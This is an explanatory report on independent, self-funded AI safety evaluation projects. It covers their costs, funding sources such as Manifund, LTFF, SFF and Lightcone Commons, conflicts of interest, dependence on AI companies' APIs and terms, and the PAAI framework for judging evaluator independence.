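# Independent, self-funded AI safety evaluation projects: money, conflicts of interest and credibility

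## What counts as an independent, self-funded evaluation project

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. The term also covers graded assessments of AI companies' safety practices. Most of this work happens inside the companies themselves, and governments, universities, nonprofits and commercial firms do much of the rest. Some comes from one person, or a few founders, who work outside all of these organizations and pay for the testing themselves.

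The customers and regulators who use evaluation results can seldom check them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how test scores circulate among AI companies, buyers, funders and regulators. It treats a score as a proxy for something the buyer cannot assess directly. Readers therefore look at who produced the score, and small projects commonly describe themselves as "independent".

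An independent research project, in the strict sense, is one that its founder or founders run outside any university, AI company, government body or established institute. It is self-funded if it runs mostly on the founders' own money and unpaid time. A project can meet both conditions without outside review, which is a check of the work by competent people who did not take part in it and do not answer to its author. The main questions about any evaluator are therefore who employs the researchers, who pays, who can stop publication, and who checks the work.

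### The parts of an evaluation

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has the plainest vocabulary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance for evaluators outside the AI companies.

An evaluation starts with test items, which are individual questions or problems. The evaluator sends each item to a model, usually through paid API access over the internet. This access shows the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. A grader then marks each response. The grader can be a person, a program that compares the response with a stored answer, or a second language model (an "LLM judge"). An LLM judge follows a rubric, a written scale that states what a response must contain to earn each level. The evaluator combines the marks into a score, such as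 the share of items the model got right.

Each of these parts involves choices that can change the score. The evaluator decides how much reasoning effort to allow the model, whether to test it with its safeguards on, and how many attempts to count. The hosting company also matters, since different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record these details and to compare an LLM judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

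*Frontier LLM reliability panels*, a funding proposal on the donation site Manifund, describes how one person built such a test. The items provoke eight kinds of failure in ordinary office work, such as stating stale memory as current fact or giving way when the user wrongly objects. The founder ran them on five leading models and collected 1,190 graded records. A program with fixed rules graded each kind of failure. A human then read every response that the program had marked as a failure, and where the program abstained, a language model from a different company decided. Twice the founder found that a grading program had passed all its prepared checks but then gave wrong verdicts on real responses. Without the human reading, those errors would have gone into the published scores.

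TSArena, a public website for comparing how models handle dangerous requests, uses visitors' votes instead of expert grading. Two models receive the same adversarial prompt, and a visitor votes for the better response before learning which model wrote each. The site had 500 pairings in 12 categories when its founders announced it. They warned that voters may prefer a confident-sounding refusal to a thoughtful one, and they had no expert reviewers yet. The resulting score measures visitors' preferences, which are related to safety but not equivalent to it.

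Other evaluations grade a company's published practices against criteria, such as whether the company lets outsiders test a model before release. The evidence is whatever the company has disclosed. AI Lab Watch, a website where one unfunded person graded AI companies, did this, and Failure First, a single-operator project with no revenue, scored 17 organisations in the same way. The work needs no API access and consists mostly of reading. A reader can open the same documents and dispute the grade. But a person grading from public documents cannot see practices, good or bad, that the company keeps private, and repeating the exercise will not reveal them. The grades also depend heavily on which criteria the founder chose and how much weight each one gets. A model test lets the evaluator observe behaviour directly, but only in the situations the test items cover, and it reveals little about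 how the company would respond to a warning.

### The evaluators they compete with for attention

Company teams do most of the testing that accompanies a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models' abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones worked with several companies, and some had received money from companies whose models they helped evaluate.

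Government institutes form another group. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that outside evaluators bring legitimacy because they have no stake in the result and can choose which risks to examine. It also considers the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. That caution applies to its own work too.

Other evaluators are nonprofits with staff and donors. METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, lists 25 technical staff. For-profit firms sell evaluations to the developers. Gray Swan, for example, offers companies automated attacks on their models and comparisons with rival models, according to its marketing page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*.

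The usual contrast to a self-funded project is a *funded evaluator*, an organisation with staff and outside money that tests AI systems it did not build. A person working on savings does not fit easily into existing classifications of the field. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes development by governments, governments with contractors, third parties on grants, and AI companies. A founder without a grant belongs to none of these groups.

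### Employment, money, publication and checking

The four answers don't necessarily go together. An evaluator that takes no company money may still not be free to publish, or may have nobody checking its work.

The founder of the reliability panels has no institution behind the project, has paid for everything published so far, and has no client who could withhold a result. The project's weak point is checking, because everything else is judged against labels from one human rater. The proposal mentions an outside contributor, a physician who maintains a medical AI benchmark and whose code change the founder accepted in July. That help is useful, but it falls well short of a review of the findings.

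METR has employees, a conflict-of-interest policy and a long list of donors. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, made the same distinction in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, saying that METR had accepted access but not payment for running evaluations. Even without company money, METR did not always control what it could publish. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. METR asked people not to call those pilots audits. It now publishes assessments of companies and commits to disclosing in them any conflicts of interest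 it could not remove.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls itself an "independent nonprofit" on its *Funders* page. The page lists a grant of more than $22 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, as well as engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, and before accepting a partner, its staff ask whether they will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. By Epoch's account, then, a company may pay for part of the work without gaining a say over the conclusions. It is hard to judge from a funding page how well that holds under pressure, but the arrangement is at least coherent, and it shows why who pays and who can stop publication are separate questions. Fide AI, a much smaller project, attempts a similar separation. Its *Independence policy*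 bars a participant who pays for an evaluation from influencing its method, scoring or publication.

People can run an evaluation project while holding jobs unrelated to it. Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *About the Institute* describes an "independent research institute" coordinated by its founder. Its two founders are employed elsewhere, one as a director at the retailer Zalando and the other as head of a research institute belonging to an energy group. Practitioners in the institute's network both contribute to projects and review them. Their review of a framework can perhaps count as outside review, but only if they did not help write it.

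These projects use "independent" in several senses. In *An independent, open-source safety benchmark for frontier LLMs and AI agents*, another Manifund proposal, it means that the project takes no money from the developers whose models it tests, which is consistent with the founders asking others for funding in the same document. For the reliability panels, it has so far meant having no funder. Ornis Research's *About our research* uses it for a group "unaffiliated with any large company or specific university", which describes the group's affiliation but not its funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* calls a well-financed research organisation a "growing, independent institution", and one of its main supporters is a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

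None of these uses of "independent" is dishonest, but a reader learns very little from the word alone. Emerging Evaluations Project's *About* describes an "independent publication" by two researchers, Philippe and Angelica, and gives no surnames, employer or funder. The project does publish its code so that others can rerun the experiments. Dokima Research, which tests how models handle manipulation, withholds working prompts to guard against misuse and shares important findings with the company concerned before publishing them. This does not let the company block publication, but it does give the company time to prepare a response before the public sees the findings.

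### What an institution normally supplies

A researcher at a university or an established institute can take for granted a salary, colleagues who read drafts, legal cover, access to models, a name that readers recognise, and somebody to carry on the work when a colleague leaves.

*Open Evaluation Robustness Lab* gives an idea of what independent evaluation costs. For a 90-day project, Morong, an independent research engineer, asked for $24,000 for working time, $7,000 for model use and computing, $3,000 for a workstation, and $2,000 for storage, software and hosting. Morong also asked for $4,000 for technical review and independent replication (a repeat of the test by other people). Researchers at an institution get much of this review and replication free, for example from a colleague who raises an objection at a seminar or a statistician down the corridor. Someone working alone has to pay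 for it or persuade a stranger to do it as a favour.

Legal protection does not appear in a project's budget, but it matters because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can mean deliberately provoking that behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an open letter of March 2024, with more than 350 signatories, that asked for a "safe harbor" to protect outside evaluators who test in good faith. People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have company promises, accepted rules for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. The signatories saw no comparable protection for AI safety research. An employer's lawyers do not close that gap, but they help protect a researcher's own savings from legal claims.

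Model access depends partly on reputation. METR has received access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, whereas an unknown founder normally buys API access like any other customer. An unknown founder also has to give readers another reason to pay attention. For Dokima, that reason is its founder's seven years in cryptocurrency marketing, where the founder saw paid reviews and manufactured opinion firsthand. This experience is relevant to studying manipulation, but readers cannot assess it as quickly as they can recognize a well-known organization.

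If an AI company offers the founder of the reliability panels a job, the founder plans to return the unspent part of the grant and leave the method documents for anyone who wants them. METR, by contrast, can still finish a report after losing an employee.

### Why founders go without

One attraction of independent, self-funded projects is speed. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on July 16, the founder of the reliability panels tested it the same week, without having to wait for anyone's approval.

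Freedom to choose topics seems to matter at least as much. In *AI research innovation and safety*, Ted describes 18 months of work on failures that emerge only in long, adversarial conversations with chatbots. He believes institutional testing includes too few of these conversations. Ornis Research wants safety research to draw on more research traditions than the current literature does. TSArena's founders started from the complaint that the companies that build the models are largely the ones that evaluate their safety.

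Some founders distrust outside funding. *Social enterprise designed to insulate a lab from external pressures* describes a plan to support a safety laboratory with cybersecurity contracts and rejects venture capital (VC): "I do not want any VC going into the lab". The worry has some basis, since Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes many assessor organisations as small and therefore vulnerable to dependence on the companies they evaluate.

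These reasons deserve a little caution because several come from appeals for donations, where a founder has an incentive to present working alone as a principle. In the reliability panels proposal, for example, the founder describes the team as "one person, on purpose", but also seeks volunteer raters and discloses a second grant application, for $10,000, that was still pending. For this founder, and probably for many others, self-funding is partly a conviction and partly the only option while waiting for funders to decide.

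## What the work costs and who pays for it

In a small evaluation, the founder's working time usually costs more than the use of the models. Nobody sends an invoice for that time, and some founders leave it out of their budgets.

### The cost of one run

AI companies sell API access by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a little shorter than an English word. They charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads.

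Suppose a founder sends 1,000 prompts to 10 models. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the founder collects five answers (samples) per prompt from each model, or 50,000 in all. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, that makes 50 million output tokens, which cost $1,000 at $20 per million. The $20 is a round figure for a strong commercial model, and many smaller models cost far less.

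The remaining costs in the table below are based on prompts of 500 tokens and an input price of $4 per million tokens. An LLM judge reads 2,000 tokens for each answer (the prompt, the answer and the rubric) and writes 100. The founder then checks 1,000 of the judge's marks by hand, at three minutes each, and values their time at $40 an hour.

| Part of the work | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the models | 50 million output tokens | $1,000 |
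| Prompts | 25 million input tokens | $100 |
| LLM judge | 100 million input and 5 million output tokens | $500 |
| Human check of the judge | 50 hours | $2,000 |
| Writing items and code, analysis, report | 200 hours | $8,000 |
| Total | | $11,600 |

Model use makes up $1,600 of this, or about 14%. A founder who works unpaid only has to pay the $1,600, which is why one person can attempt such a project. Free credits from the companies can lower that amount.

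Several ordinary choices raise the cost quickly, such as testing a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Many current models do this, and companies generally charge for the reasoning as output. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost in the first line of the table rises from $1,000 to $6,000.

Long conversations are also expensive because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and the evaluator pays for that reading. In a 20-turn conversation with 200-token messages and 800-token replies, the model writes 16,000 tokens but reads 194,000, so the input costs more than twice as much as the output. Halving the conversation to 10 turns cuts the reading to 47,000 tokens, about a quarter. Companies often discount repeated input, which reduces the cost, but a founder who studies long conversations, as Ted does, still pays much more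 per result than one who asks single questions.

The founder can save money by using fewer prompts, but the scores will be less precise. If a model passes about half of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. With 250 prompts, the cost of running the model falls by three quarters and the standard error doubles to 3.2 points. That is precise enough to show that one model fails twice as often as another, but not to rank models whose scores differ by two or three points. Extra samples of the same prompt help less than new prompts, because a model's answers to one prompt tend to be similar.

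### Long tasks

Testing costs more when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps for hours or days. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind, made up of 68 open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

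At that limit, testing one model costs up to $20,400. Epoch spent roughly $20,000 running the benchmark on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which solved two problems. The other four models Epoch tested solved none and used up their budgets on every problem, so the whole comparison may have cost close to $100,000. Grading was easy because the proof checker did it.

Epoch made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varied setups. Including the benchmark run, all the attempts cost over $220,000 and brought the number of solved problems to five. The successful attempts on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, more than the benchmark allowed. Astra solved one of those problems in two of four attempts. Because the setups also differed, the larger budgets may not fully explain the new solutions. Still, if an evaluator reports that a model cannot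 do something after one cheap attempt, the failure may reflect the budget more than the model's ability. This is a problem for self-funded projects, whose budgets are nearly always small. They should at least publish the spending limit beside the score.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) covers another set of unsolved problems, on which each model gets four attempts per problem and up to one million output tokens per attempt. At $20 per million output tokens, that comes to at most $80 per problem before input costs. A founder could afford to run 25 such problems on one model for $2,000, but not on ten models every few months.

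### Why the cost recurs

A published score describes one version of one model, and the leading model changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined measure of performance across many tests, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an Epoch count of 17 lead changes between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

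Adding one model to the simple test in the table costs about $160 in model use. Testing the 17 successive leading models over those 28 months would have cost about $2,700, which many people with a salary could afford. Seventeen runs of the Erdős benchmark at its spending limit would have cost about $347,000. Keeping either project useful would cost more, because readers also use the runners-up and the cheaper versions, so those need testing too, and a founder who changes the grading has to run the older models again.

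Test items also have to be replaced. Once solutions are public, companies may train later models on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of ability. Epoch AI announced the Erdős benchmark on September 1, 2026, with 68 problems that had all been unsolved in August. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems, according to Epoch's page for the benchmark. Epoch can drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare the models on the rest. A solo founder can do the same but eventually has to write new items, which takes labour rather than model use.

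### How long savings last

The *runway* of a project is the number of months it can go on before its money is spent:

runway = savings ÷ (monthly living costs + monthly evaluation costs − monthly income)

Ahmad Abby, an independent researcher in Manchester, founded MTCP, a self-funded programme that tests whether models keep to their constraints over several turns of conversation. Abby asked for at least $8,000 on Manifund to cover six months of API use and hosting and to finish a publication. That is about $1,330 a month, a realistic figure for evaluation costs.

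A founder with those costs might have $30,000 in savings, living costs of $2,500 a month and $1,000 a month from part-time work. Spending would exceed income by $2,830 a month, so the savings would last 10.6 months, or 7.8 months without the part-time work.

If someone gives this founder $8,000, it pays for six months of evaluations but extends the runway by less than three months, to 13.4 months, because most of the founder's spending is on rent and food. Grants that cover only model use therefore suit people whose living costs are already met, and only slightly delay when anyone else runs out of money.

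A founder can also use the formula to work out when to apply for money. If a funder needs eight months to decide and pay, a founder with 10.6 months of runway has less than three months to apply. Publishing the first results beforehand would strengthen the application, but may take longer than that.

### What founders ask for

In public proposals, founders budget for their own time very differently. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, a US charity led by its founder, Aureliusz DeSimone, asked Manifund's donors for $15,000 to build its open-source safety benchmark: $9,000 for API use, $4,500 for researcher time and $1,500 for publication. It planned to test 8 to 12 models in multi-turn conversations and tasks with tools, so the API budget comes to $750 to $1,125 per model. At $40 an hour, the $4,500 covers about 112 hours, less than half the time in the table above, for a more complicated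 test. DeSimone would presumably have to work many of the remaining hours unpaid.

Abby's budget for MTCP includes no wage. It allocates 55% to API use ($4,400 of the $8,000 minimum request), 20% to hosting ($1,600), 15% to research and publication ($1,200), and 10% to work with standards bodies ($800). Morong's 90-day budget, described earlier, put 60% towards working time, which is much closer to what the work costs. Abby's request is easier for a small donor to meet, but it doesn't show that the founder is subsidising the project with unpaid work, which could stop at any time.

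The size of a project's output does not indicate its budget either. By Abby's own count, MTCP had completed 183,924 evaluations of 32 models in 12 months without outside money. Running many short, automatically graded exchanges can be quite cheap, and the count does not measure how well anyone checked the grades.

Neither appeal led to a recorded grant. The foundation had raised about $1,900 in donations over the previous 12 months, and its applications to two larger funds were pending. Abby reported no external funding. Abby wrote all the later comments under the MTCP proposal, including two addressed to a potential funder by name. None of them mentions a donation.

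### Savings and spare time

Savings are available immediately, come without conditions, and let a founder start before anyone else believes in the project. Ted had raised no money after 18 months of volunteer work. He had never asked for any before, and he said he would continue with or without funding.

A founder can also keep a job and work on the project in the evenings. If the salary covers all the costs, the runway formula no longer sets a limit, but the work takes longer. The 250 hours of labour in the table take 25 weeks at ten hours a week. At the recent pace, the leading model would change three or four times before the report came out.

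Some older accounts make going full-time look easier than it is now. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 2021 guide, is by a researcher who expected to earn about $90,000 that year from independent work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote grant applications in about a day and got decisions in roughly a month, but his first grant came about a year after he left a data-science job. His work was theoretical, so he had no large bill for model use, and the fund he recommended most highly, the Long-Term Future Fund, is now closing.

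### Readers and donors

Subscriptions and small donations don't need a committee's approval, and no single donor can easily stop the project by leaving, but the project needs an audience. 383 people would have to pay $10 a month each, before fees and tax, to cover the $3,830 a month that the founder in the runway example spends. A technical report on chatbot failures may not attract that many subscribers. The $1,900 that the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation raised in a year would pay the model bill for the test in the table once, with $300 left over.

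Manifund collects such donations in public. The founder posts a plan, a budget and a minimum funding goal, and donors make pledges. If the project reaches the minimum and Manifund approves it, the founder gets the money. Otherwise the donors get it back, so a founder doesn't end up with $500 for work that needs $8,000. But nobody has to read the proposal, so the founder can't count on an answer by any particular date.

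Manifund also handles payments for funders who run organised rounds. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes one such round in 2026, which offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risks from AI. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, and one of the three reviewers, Gavin Leech, was looking for evaluations. The reviewers aimed to decide by July 28, about two weeks after the priority deadline. These terms fit a small evaluation project better than almost any other funding available in 2026, but this was a single round, and its planned decision date has passed.

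### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place to apply for a small grant. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which uses data up to 2024. The median was $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). From 2017 on, LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million.

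In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the funder best known for backing individuals, announced that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons, among them that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Another reason, more relevant to solo evaluators, was that many of the fund's legally complex grants, which included grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

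The closure also affected pending LTFF applications, including those from the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation and Abby. Where applicants had given permission, the managers moved almost all live applications to a new platform, Lightcone Commons. They planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the platform's first round.

The rest goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as LTFF's successor. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. *Closing the LTFF* says the new fund's scope still includes the kind of legally awkward grants that troubled LTFF, and its author understands that EA Funds is working on better procedures for them. EA Funds aims to reply quickly but promises no particular response time, and it warns that the first few months will be slower. So far the fund has about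 $1 million in seed money, enough for some 23 grants at LTFF's average size of about $43,000, and solo evaluators will compete for it with every other early-stage project in AI safety and governance.

Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a larger grant program, whose founder expects participating funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hopes for similar sums every three months. The largest contribution, $10 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, depends on other funders giving another $10 million. Independent evaluators, who assess grants rather than AI systems, rank the projects, and the funders choose whose rankings to follow.

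Individuals can apply from most countries. If their work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, meaning an existing charity receives and administers the money for them. Anyone who applied by August 23, 2026 should get an answer by about October 23, and later applicants by about January 23, 2027. Funders then have two months to pay, so someone who just missed the August deadline could wait seven months for the money. The platform also lets funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, which is faster, but a founder without connections may find it hard to reach those people.

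### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn also funds the 2026 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Applications for the main round closed on April 22, and recommendations are due in September. Late applications move to the next round. A round takes about six to eight months, during which the leading AI model would change about four times.

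SFF's eligibility rules exclude many self-funded projects. SFF cannot recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor, and the agreement with the sponsor must be in place before the person applies. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation meets this condition because it is a registered charity. A founder like Ted would first have to persuade a charity to sponsor the project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes smaller, faster payments called Speculation Grants. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, but approvals happen on a rolling basis and SFF's guidance gives no deadline for decisions. A Speculation Grant also guarantees a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this figure leaves out everyone SFF turned away before evaluation, so it is not a success rate.

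### The Alignment Project and other institutional grants

UK AISI created the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that has more than £27 million. OpenAI, whose models many evaluators test, contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) of that. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the contribution does not create a new programme or selection process, or influence the existing one. It pays for more of the projects that UK AISI's reviewers had already vetted in the current round, so founders cannot apply for OpenAI's money separately.

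The fund is a poor match for most self-funded evaluation projects. It typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. The lower figure is about $67,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used, more than four times what the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation asked for. The fund supports research on making AI systems safer, so an evaluator would have to show how a test contributes to that. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 7.5% of the applications.

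Foresight Institute's Secure AI Grant suits a small project better. Under the terms it published in late 2025, individuals may apply, grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, and the institute aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. It gives out $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. It may pay for longer or larger projects in instalments, so a founder may not have the whole award at the start.

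Even small grants are hard to win. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that 42 of 654 applications, about 6.4%, succeeded in the blog's grant programme, which is open to projects in many fields. If a founder had a 7% chance with each of five funders, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one grant would be about 30%. Funders look for similar things, so the true chance is probably lower for a weak proposal and higher for a strong one. Funders also increasingly share applications. Lightcone Commons has imported live proposals from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and LTFF, which saves founders paperwork but may mean that the same few people judge a project each time.

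### Consulting

Paid client work can start sooner than a grant if the founder already knows someone who needs it, and the founder doesn't have to convince the client that the evaluation project is promising. At $100 an hour, about 38 hours of work a month would cover the $3,830 of living and evaluation costs in the runway example, before tax. That is about a quarter of a full-time month, not counting the time spent finding clients and chasing invoices.

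AI companies will pay people who can test language models, but they are often the wrong clients because they are the companies the project is supposed to assess. Epoch takes such work and tries to keep editorial control, and it has staff and a large grant to fall back on if a client leaves. A solo founder with one client and three months of savings would find it much harder to refuse a client's request. Work in another field, like the cybersecurity contracts in the social-enterprise plan described earlier, reduces that pressure but leaves less time for evaluations.

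## What still depends on the companies being tested

A founder who takes no money from AI companies usually still has to buy access to their models. The maker of a closed model does not let others download it, so anyone who wants to test it needs an account with the company or a host the company has approved. The company decides what the account shows, when to change the model, and whether to keep the account open.

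### What an API shows and hides

Through an API, an evaluator can count how often a model gives a dangerous answer but often can't find out why. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a request fails, evaluators often can't tell whether a separate filter caught the prompt, the model declined, or the interface cut off the answer. Someone who reports that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests may have measured a filter that the company could replace without changing the model.

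Researchers who want to study a model in more depth ask for its raw numerical scores for each possible next token and a copy of the model from before its safety training. Companies rarely provide either for closed models. Most of these limits don't apply to open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for download. Testers can also run a local copy without an account that the company could close. But a project that tests only open-weight models produces no results on closed ones, which include OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models.

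### What the customer agrees to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to all its API customers, from banks to individual founders. Anthropic may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It may also suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its usage policy, and it accepts no liability for what the customer loses as a result. It promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute within 45 days, either can go to arbitration. For a founder in Manchester, like Abby, the arbitration would take place in Dublin, and few people would pursue it over an account worth a few hundred dollars a month.

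OpenAI can also limit or suspend access. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from a website that tracks company terms, lists three grounds for doing so: a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or policies, and the need to prevent harm.

These rules are harder on safety evaluators than on most customers because safety tests look like misuse. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended over public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge how common this was. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. This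 evidence dates from early 2024, and OpenAI, at least, has since replaced its terms.

A company can also make an exception for testing. According to *Anthropic bans OpenAI from using Claude for training* (Gülen, 2025), Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to its model Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI had breached its terms, but kept some access open for benchmarking and safety work. Anthropic chose to do this in a dispute with a powerful rival, and its commercial terms don't give a small evaluator a right to similar access.

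A founder who tests ten companies' models can lose their account with one and still test the other nine. But the missing results may be for the company with the most reason to dislike them, and the founder can't use their savings to restore access.

### Models that change or disappear

A June 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* allowed the company to update its services periodically and required it to notify customers only if an update materially reduced what the services could do. A small change in how often a model refused requests might not meet that condition. The customer's remedy was to cancel, which does little to help a founder who wants to keep testing the model. Founders can detect some unannounced changes by running a fixed set of old prompts alongside every new test, but a shift in the answers won't show what the company changed.

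Model retirement is a bigger obstacle to replication. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous research often requires continual access to an unchanged model. Once a company removes a closed model from its API and from other hosts, outsiders can't send it another prompt. If the founder has kept the transcripts, other people can still regrade the old answers and may find mistakes like the faulty grading programs in the reliability panels. But they can't check whether the model would answer the same way again, or try a fairer version of a prompt that looks loaded. Slow projects suffer most, because a founder who needs 25 weeks of evenings to finish a report leaves other people 25 fewer weeks to repeat the test.

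### Credits and researcher programmes

Companies keep control of the free credits they grant. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), unused credits normally expire after a year, and OpenAI can suspend or cancel the balance along with the account. The same rules apply to credits bought in advance, so prepaying offers a founder little extra security. Customers also may not transfer credits, so a founder with $500 left cannot give them to a stranger who has offered to repeat the test.

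*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) compares the terms that access programmes had published by December 2025. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program both supported one project at a time, and researchers had to reapply for the next. None of the commercial programmes had public rules on what recipients could publish. Recipients may in practice be free to publish whatever they find, but they have no public promise to cite if a company objects.

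OpenAI also has a network of outside testers selected from applicants. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI commissions the work and decides who gets it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Joining might bring a founder useful contacts, but OpenAI would choose the questions.

### Access before release

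A founder with an ordinary account can usually test a model only once it is on sale, so the findings come after the company has decided to release it. Companies give a few evaluators earlier access. Even outside evaluators whose results companies rely on typically get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

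In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their organisations, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that tensions over publication have already appeared. It also describes a California law, also passed in September, that lets the state recognise qualified evaluators. Developers don't have to hire one, so recognition alone would not give a project's founder access to an unreleased model.

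### The PAAI framework

Adan and colleagues developed PAAI to analyse who controls an evaluation. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. Infrastructure here includes computing power, model access, data, tools and funding. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and sustain the work over time. The name comes from the framework's four dimensions:

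- **Power** is control over the evaluation's design and infrastructure.
- **Access** covers the conditions for using the infrastructure, such as who is eligible, how long access lasts, and whether evaluators run the models themselves.
- **Adequacy** is whether the resources are sufficient and the tasks suit the setting. It draws on AEF-1, a minimum standard for outside evaluations.
- **Independence** is whether evaluators can choose what to test, probe it hard, publish, and continue across model releases without needing anyone's approval.

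Power has two parts. *Design authority* means deciding what to test, how to score it and how to analyse the results. *Infrastructure authority* means controlling the resources so that no provider can withdraw them at will. Under this rule, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, while free credits from a provider give only partial authority. An evaluator can have one kind of authority without the other, so there are four configurations:

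| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Kenya's institute in a joint test of AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | Evaluator | Others, or none used | Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages |
| Constrained independence | Evaluator | Evaluator, or partial | SAfriSenti, a South African study of sentiment in tweets |
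| Execution without design | Others | Evaluator | The EU AI Office in the same joint test |

The evidence comes partly from public documents on twelve African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their disagreements. Only two projects were rated highly independent, and both had authority over their design and infrastructure. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition on grant-funded hardware, and SAfriSenti used university computers and paid cloud services.

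Uhura's African-led team designed its own benchmark and published freely. But it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their APIs, with free credits from OpenAI, and either company could have ended the team's access to its models. Adan and colleagues rated Uhura's independence as partial. They found no project with more than partial independence among those that controlled their design but not their infrastructure.

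A lack of hardware does not fully explain the pattern. A Barcelona team used a single consumer graphics card to train a model that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but the paper describes no role for them in the design or analysis.

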